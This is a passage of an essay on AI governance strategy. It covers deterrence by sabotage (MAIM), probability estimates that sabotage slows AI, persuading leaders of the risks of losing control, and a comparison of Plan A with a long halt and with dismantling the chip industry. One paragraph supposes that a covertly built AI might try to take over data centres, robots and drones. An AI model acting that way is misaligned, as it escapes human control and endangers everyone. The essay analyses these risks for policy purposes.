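*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already deter one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state sought AI dominance, its rivals would fear that it would succeed or lose control of its AI. They could respond by secretly degrading its training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres with missiles.

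To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. To stop terrorists, they would have states track chips, prevent smuggling and protect the parameters of powerful models from theft, rather than rely on sabotage.

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, using Chinese sabotage of American AI development as the example. He gives a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that threatened sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months.

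One objection Delaney reviews is that AI has no clear red line. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a country can expand its data centres gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. He answers that ambiguity can also deter, and that a rival could begin with cyberattacks to show where its limits are. Another objection is that China may fear retaliation too much to strike. A third is that the United States could continue developing AI in underground data centres or spread training across many sites. Delaney thinks this would take time and money, since computing power is currently concentrated in places that are fairly easy to attack.

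Sabotage doesn't help much against a bullish actor with a small project, because saboteurs have to know where to strike. It deters governments that think they need enormous clusters, but inspectors would probably find those clusters anyway.

Planning for the most bullish actor can also make one government's extreme beliefs dangerous to everyone else. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that rivals may miss real advances, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. A government that thinks 1,000 chips are enough to build dangerous AI could see a threat in an ordinary university cluster. If each country decides for itself when to attack, the one with the lowest estimate of how many chips are needed is likely to attack first. A treaty at least requires that country to take its complaint to an inspector before attacking.

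Some Americans are already discussing attacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which a former Obama-era national security adviser calls for the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. If such preparations became public, they might deter China from building large data centres, or encourage it to hide its work in smaller ones.

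AI 2040's Plan A uses sabotage differently. Under what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, each side builds its newest data centres where the other can reach them. A country caught cheating could then lose its declared chips even if nobody had found the hidden ones. This makes the penalty larger and more credible, but the other side must still discover that a hidden project exists and be sure enough to act.

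### Persuading leaders that they would not survive

Persuasion has an advantage over penalties and sabotage because it can work even if nobody would ever find the project. In the earlier example, a leader values superintelligence at 100 and losing control of it at −400. If he puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent, the gains and losses cancel out:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

He would have no reason to hide even one chip, however confident he was that it would work.

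The website of If Anyone Builds It says that leaders should be far more pessimistic than this. It argues that building a superintelligence would be suicide because nobody is close to being able to control one, and that a leader who understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. It points out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

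The North Korean example is only partly reassuring. Fear of destruction stopped the country from using its weapons but not from building them, and a compute treaty has to stop countries from building powerful AI. A leader might hope to develop such an AI as a deterrent and never release it. Fear would stop him only if he understood that he could lose control of the AI during development, before he decided to use it.

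The main counter-argument, from a participant in the AI 2040 discussion, is that frightened states would still want an edge and would secretly exceed whatever limit they had agreed on. Suppose AI at the treaty's limit has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which a state would count as a loss of 400. Going slightly further would give the state an edge worth 20 and raise the chance of disaster to 3 percent. The added expected loss is only 8, so the state would cheat. Going all the way to superintelligence would gain it 100 but raise the chance of disaster to 50 percent, an added expected loss of 196, so it would refuse.

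On these figures, fear deters a country from going straight to superintelligence but not from taking a small step toward it. If each side discovers the other's step and takes another, the two could approach superintelligence without either having chosen it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. That is true, but inspectors could hardly rely on it when deciding which buildings to leave uninspected.

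Warnings meant to discourage violations could also encourage them. A leader who is told that superintelligence is possible, near and fatal may accept the first two claims but think his own scientists could stay in control. He then becomes more bullish and more likely to cheat. Campaigners can reduce this risk by concentrating on the evidence on whether superintelligence can be controlled and saying less about how few chips a project might need.

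### Plan A compared with a long halt

A treaty can also deter a small project by reducing what it could gain. Under Plan A, permitted AI keeps improving, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. A covert project that falls short of superintelligence may then have no better AI than everyone else uses legally. Under a long halt, which AI 2040 calls Plan S, permitted AI doesn't improve, so any progress a covert project makes puts it further ahead.

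How much this matters depends on what the potential violator believes. Suppose both agreements begin when an open race would reach superintelligence in one year, and Plan A makes the same progress steadily over ten years. A covert project has a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had. The table shows the covert project's position in years of open-race progress.

| Expected effect of a tenfold cut in compute | Covert project under a halt | Covert project under Plan A |
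|---|---|---|
| Progress is 8 times slower | 0.5 years ahead after ten years | 0.5 years behind after ten years |
| Progress is 6 times slower | 0.7 years ahead after ten years | 0.3 years behind after ten years |
| Progress is 3.5 times slower | Superintelligence in about 6 years | Superintelligence in about 6 years |
| Progress is 1.5 times slower | Superintelligence in about 2 years | Superintelligence in about 2 years |

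Plan A deters a government that accepts the planners' central estimate of a sixfold slowdown. It does not deter one that expects a slowdown of less than about 4.8-fold, because that government thinks it would overtake the legal laboratories by cheating. That threshold is well inside the planners' 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8, so a government could expect to win based on an estimate the planners consider reasonable.

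Participants in the AI 2040 discussion debated this comparison using the example of a covert project with 100,000 chips. A critic of Plan A asked why governments with enough political will for such a deal would not dismantle the chip industry instead. They could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, then disperse the engineers. He thought checking that nobody was rebuilding chip factories would be much easier than restricting dangerous research.

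A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would be more dangerous than under Plan A, where they would confer little strategic advantage. After a decade without a chip industry, a 10- to 100-fold improvement in algorithms might have brought the covert project within a few years of automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart AI safely might be stalled. He said that the team had tried to model such situations and that it was not obvious which approach was better.

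The critic was less afraid of the covert project. He expected spies to find it, and he doubted that a smarter AI alone would be enough to win. The world would be in trouble if the AI could build invincible armies of microscopic robots in a basement. But if it first had to build ordinary robots, factories and drones, other countries would notice, because nobody else would have anything like them, and would bomb the sites. He thought Plan A was more vulnerable, since a secretly built AI could try to take over some of the vast data centres, robots and drones that the deal had allowed.

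Chip failures support the critic's argument. If a fifth of the chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, only about 11,000 of the 100,000 would remain after ten years. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would roughly compensate for the loss, and a hundredfold improvement would leave the project with about ten times the effective computing power it had at the start. The project might avoid some of the loss by keeping spare chips switched off. The critic's argument about visible factories is weaker because it assumes a limit to what a superintelligence could do with few physical resources, and a bullish government might reject that assumption too.

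Plan A's defenders also doubt that a halt would last. In the comments on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one reader preferred a halt and saw more political momentum behind it. Another replied with the main case for Plan A, which is that a deal against all AI progress could not last for millennia, and the world would face the same choices again when it ended. Governments that expected a halt to collapse would also want to keep hidden chips in reserve.

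As a middle course, a participant in the AI 2040 discussion proposed that governments severely restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. But the published research would also reach covert projects, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips they needed to hide.

One of Plan A's developers expects that, if the plan lasts, lie detectors and AI verification tools would make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. The AI permitted under Plan A would help build those tools, and a halt might have to do without them. But that AI would also be close to superintelligence by then, so a country that openly broke the deal would have much less work left to reach superintelligence than it would under a halt.

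Dismantling the chip industry would make a low detection target more practical. Inspectors looking for 100 chips today would have to distinguish them from thousands of legal clusters in universities, banks and hospitals. If governments had destroyed most AI chips, few legal clusters would remain to cause false alarms, and investigating every alarm would disturb fewer people. In that world, where a small covert project has the most to gain, the stopping rule would justify a lower target than it does under Plan A.
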